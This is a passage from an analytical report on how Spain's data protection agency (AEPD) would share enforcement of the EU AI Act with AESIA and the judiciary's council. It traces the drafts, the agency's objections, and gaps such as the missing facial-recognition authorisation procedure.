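Own-initiative cases fell from 42 to 14, which is awkward for an agency that wants to act before people complain. These figures include data breach investigations but do not count guidance or warnings, so they understate its preventive work. Still, inspectors busy with complaints have less time to look for unreported problems. The agency hopes that AI will save some time by sorting and summarising complaints, but its policy requires staff to check the results.

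## The agency's role in enforcing the EU AI Act

The AEPD supervises AI with its powers under the GDPR. Spain must designate it as a market surveillance authority before it can also enforce the AI Act. The government first proposed this in March 2025 and has since changed which systems the agency would supervise.

### What Article 74(8) requires

The AI Act largely leaves countries free to choose their market surveillance authorities. Article 74(8) restricts the choice for high-risk systems, including biometric ones, used in policing, border control and migration, justice, and democratic processes. These include programs meant to assess the reliability of evidence, examine asylum applications, help judges interpret the law or influence how people vote.

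A country must assign supervision of these systems either to data protection authorities or to a body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU law on data protection in criminal matters. Such a body takes no instructions and has its own staff and budget. Its members serve for at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify. These conditions are strict because the state often uses the AI, so an inspector who answered to a minister might have to investigate a police force run by another minister in the same government.

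The AEPD already meets the conditions, but Article 74(8) allows Spain to choose another equally independent body instead.

In a 2025 statement, the agency said it could already act against prohibited AI systems if they processed personal data. The AI Act's bans apply alongside other EU law, so a company that builds a face database from scraped photographs also needs a legal ground under the GDPR, which it would struggle to find. The agency could fine the company under the GDPR and order it to delete the photographs. It could not impose the AI Act's higher fines or act against a manipulative system that processed no personal data.

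### The March 2025 draft

The *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, the first draft of the Spanish law from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, largely matched what Cotino had predicted in Congress a few weeks earlier. It gave the AEPD and the regional data protection authorities oversight of high-risk systems used in policing, migration and border control. They would also enforce the bans on predicting from a person's profile whether they will commit a crime, on using biometrics to infer traits such as race or political opinions, and on live facial recognition by police in public places.

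The judiciary's data protection directorate would supervise AI in the courts, and the Central Electoral Board would supervise AI in elections. AESIA would supervise most other systems, including those used in hiring and education.

The draft also set out how police could get permission for live facial recognition, which the AI Act calls "real-time" remote biometric identification. The Act allows it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and only in countries that have passed detailed rules. Under the draft, police would apply to an administrative court for each use, naming the people they were looking for, the area and a period of up to a month, which the court could renew. If the court did not reply within 48 hours, the request would be refused. In an emergency police could start first, but if the court then refused, they had to stop at once and delete the results. Police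 also had to tell the AEPD about each decision and how many people it affected.

### The agency's objections

The government revised the draft and consulted the agency again. In report 0005/2026, the legal service of the AEPD (2026) welcomed some of the changes but had serious objections to the rest.

The legal service first objected to the government's impact assessment, which put the cost of the law at zero on the grounds that AESIA already had staff who could help the other authorities with the more technical parts of supervision. The legal service replied that Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires countries to give each authority adequate staff, funds and equipment. Technical help from AESIA would also leave much of the work uncovered, such as handling complaints, recording incidents, advising organisations and withdrawing products from the market.

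The agency had estimated, in response to the first draft, that it would need €3 million for a new AI unit with 31 posts and 7 support posts. It then added seven senior posts and €450,000 for the extra powers in the revised version. The total of 45 posts is about 18 per cent of the 252 it had at the end of 2024. Its backlog of complaints more than doubled in 2025, so it could hardly fill the new posts from its existing staff.

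The legal service's second concern was independence. The revised draft allowed AESIA to process other authorities' cases and exercise public powers for them, under agreements with those authorities. AESIA could also impose coordination measures, take action itself after a serious incident and demand yearly reports on each authority's resources. The AEPD would need AESIA's opinion before it could open a sandbox, and all anonymous tips about AI would go to AESIA first. The legal service argued that Article 74(8) assigns tasks to data protection authorities because they are independent, so placing them under another agency's direction made no sense.

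This argument is strongest where AESIA could act without the AEPD's consent. The assistance agreements were voluntary, and an offer of help does not compromise an authority's independence if the authority can refuse it. But an authority with new duties and no new budget might be unable to refuse, so the legal service treated proper funding as the answer to both problems.

It found a similar threat in the rules on notified bodies, which check certain high-risk systems before anyone uses them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use such a system, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority the notified body. The AEPD could therefore take on that role, and the draft would have let a directorate of the digital ministry supervise and penalise it.

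The government had removed the authorisation procedure for live facial recognition but kept the penalties for breaching it. Police could therefore commit an offence by using the technology without authorisation, even though no Spanish law set out how to obtain one. The legal service called this a blank reference and asked the government either to restore the procedure or to drop the offences until a procedure existed.

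The legal service also asked the government to relieve the AEPD of overseeing high-risk policing systems and the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition. It wanted this work to go to the data protection directorate of the General Council of the Judiciary and a unit of the Prosecutor General's office, the bodies that oversee personal data used for judicial purposes. It pointed out that Spanish law already treats criminal justice data separately and that Article 74(8) allows this choice.

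The reasoning suits systems that courts or prosecutors use. It is less convincing for police who scan a crowd, because they are not exercising a judicial function. The legal service itself described the AEPD as "not the only" competent authority in this field, which implies that it is one of them.

The request is also hard to reconcile with Cotino's forecast at the hearing that the AEPD would almost certainly have to act on police uses of AI. Cotino had mentioned capacity as a condition for taking on new AI tasks, but the legal service justified the request by arguing that other bodies were better suited to the work, not by citing a lack of resources.

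### What the bill changed

The government then sent parliament a new version, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The division of work had changed considerably since the first draft:

| Use of AI | March 2025 draft | June 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | AEPD | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Migration and borders | AEPD | AEPD |
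| Biometric identification and categorisation elsewhere | AESIA | AEPD |
| Courts | Judiciary's data protection directorate | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Elections | Central Electoral Board | AESIA, after a reform |
| Hiring and education | AESIA | AESIA |

The regional data protection authorities would share the AEPD's tasks within their own areas. The Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate would supervise AI in parts of the financial sector.

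In the preamble's simpler description, the AEPD oversees borders and biometrics, the judiciary's council oversees justice, and AESIA oversees the rest. It omits that Article 5(4) also gives the council responsibility for the policing systems and for the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition. The legal service therefore got most of what it had asked for, although the Prosecutor General's office received no role. Cotino's forecast was right about borders and many biometric systems, but wrong about the police.

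The AEPD would enforce the bans on scraping images to build face databases and on inferring sensitive traits from biometrics. AESIA would enforce the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education.

Which authority supervised a biometric system would depend on the system's purpose. If a town council used cameras to recognise people at the entrance to a sports centre, the AEPD would supervise the system under both laws. If the local police used the same technology to search for a suspect, the judiciary's council would be responsible under the AI Act. A town council that wanted to use one system for both purposes would have to deal with both authorities.

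The government also accepted much of the argument about independence. Article 4(6) protects the AEPD, when it acts as a notified body, from supervision and penalties by the ministry. After a serious incident, AESIA can propose or coordinate measures but can no longer adopt them itself. The yearly reports to AESIA have become reports to the European Commission every two years, sent through AESIA. The AEPD can also open a sandbox without AESIA's prior opinion.

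The legal service wanted to exclude independent authorities from technical assistance altogether, but the government only partly accepted this. Article 5(14) still allows AESIA to support them, even in exercising public powers, as long as this does not affect their independence. The two agencies could easily disagree about when support affects independence.

The anonymous channel at AESIA disappeared, and whistleblowers would instead use Spain's general system for reporting breaches of the law. AESIA would run a single window for ordinary complaints and have ten working days to forward each one to the right authority. This is less of a threat to the AEPD, because people could also complain to it directly and because the legal service had itself suggested such a window for people who do not know which authority to approach.

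The bill does not resolve the objection about facial recognition. Article 21(3) still lists offences such as acting without authorisation or exceeding its limits, but the bill still contains no authorisation procedure. Article 21(3) also overlaps with Article 14, which makes any prohibited use of live facial recognition a very serious offence rather than a serious one. The difference may matter little in practice, because Article 39 rules out fines for public bodies. A police force that broke the rules would receive a formal reprimand and an order to correct its conduct, and individual officers might face disciplinary action.

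The bill provides no money for the AEPD's new work either. It promises sufficient resources only for AESIA, as part of that agency's reform. The legal service had also asked for at least six months to prepare, but most of the law would take effect the day after publication.

### Elections

The bill's treatment of elections is harder to reconcile with Article 74(8). It would make AESIA responsible for AI designed to influence votes and for biometric systems used in democratic processes. AESIA does not yet meet the directive's conditions because a secretary of state presides over it, and a government has an obvious interest in how election software is supervised.

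The drafters evidently saw the problem, since the election role would begin only when a separate reform of AESIA takes effect. That reform must guarantee that AESIA takes no instructions, that it appoints its leaders transparently and for a fixed term, and that the government can dismiss them only on listed grounds. If parliament enacted these guarantees, AESIA could qualify under Article 74(8).

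The bill would give the government six months to propose the reform but sets no deadline for passing it. Until the reform passes, no provision in force would name a supervisor for election AI. Article 5(9) makes AESIA the default authority for situations that the law does not expressly cover, and one could argue that this is such a situation. AESIA would then supervise election AI before becoming independent, which the delay is meant to prevent. The first draft avoided this problem by choosing the Central Electoral Board, and the bill's preamble does not explain why the government changed its mind.

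### AESIA as coordinator, and Cotino's criticism

The government had a practical reason for giving AESIA a central role. In the preamble to the 2025 draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública warned that several authorities might apply the penalties differently or even contradict one another. The concern is reasonable because the system spreads supervision across data protection, banking, insurance, the judiciary and product safety. The AI Act also requires each country to name a single contact point, and AESIA is the only one of these bodies that works solely on AI.

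Under the bill, AESIA would chair a joint commission of the authorities. The commission's decisions would not bind the AEPD, other independent authorities or the judiciary's council. This protects their independence but gives up the uniformity that the government wanted. The AEPD and the council could interpret the rules on facial recognition differently, and the commission could only try to persuade them. An authority would at least have to ask for another's opinion before making a decision that might affect the other's powers, and the other would have ten working days to reply.

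On 11 June 2026, the day before the bill appeared in the parliamentary gazette, ElHuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026) reported Cotino's concern that the bill did not rely enough on the AEPD. He expected facial recognition in Spain's public spaces, though on a smaller scale than in China or the United States, and said that it "needs guarantees". Four days later, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) quoted his warning that society "must be vigilant".

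His point about guarantees is well founded, since the bill omits the procedure under which a court would have examined each police request. His complaint about the AEPD's role is less clear-cut. The agency lost supervision of police facial recognition, but its own legal service had asked the government to assign that elsewhere, and it gained supervision of biometric systems outside policing, which the first draft had given to AESIA. Cotino has a stronger case on elections, where the government chose an agency that is not yet independent over one that already is.

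### One hiring tool, two authorities

The AEPD relied entirely on the GDPR in its September 2026 warning about a CV-screening tool. If the company goes ahead with the tool, an applicant might complain that it ranks women below equally qualified men.

The AEPD could investigate how the employer uses the applicants' data, and could stop the processing or fine the employer if it found a breach.

Under the bill, AESIA would supervise the same tool as a high-risk system. It could demand the developer's documentation and test the tool for bias. It would also check whether the employer had chosen someone competent to oversee the tool's rankings and had given it relevant information. A serious breach could cost a company up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Labour inspectors would keep their own powers over the employer.

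The investigations would overlap. Under the AI Act, employers should use the developer's information when they assess data protection risks, so poor documentation could create problems under both that Act and data protection law. AESIA would have to consult the AEPD before making a decision that affected the AEPD's powers, and take account of any fine already imposed for the same conduct. The bill prohibits punishing the same party twice for the same facts on the same legal basis, but a data protection breach and a defect in an AI product could count as different grounds. The applicant could complain through AESIA's single window, but would not become a party to any resulting penalty proceedings.

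### The timetable

The AI Act required countries to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Spain's bill reached Congress only in June 2026, when the chamber's governing board sent it to the Economy committee and gave members until 30 June to propose amendments. The Congreso de los Diputados (2026) recorded no later stage in a dossier from August 2026. The bill needs an absolute majority in the chamber's final vote on the whole text because parts of it have the rank of organic law. Germany, which had not created a special AI agency in advance, passed its law on 28 July, and Ireland had designated its authorities a year earlier.

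Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, amends the Act to simplify how it applies. The European Commission's original proposal would have postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and border control from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. On that timetable, AESIA would have no high-risk hiring rules to enforce in December 2026, even with the Spanish law in place. The bans in force since February 2025 are more urgent, because without a national law Spain has no authority with a clear power to fine anyone for breaking them.
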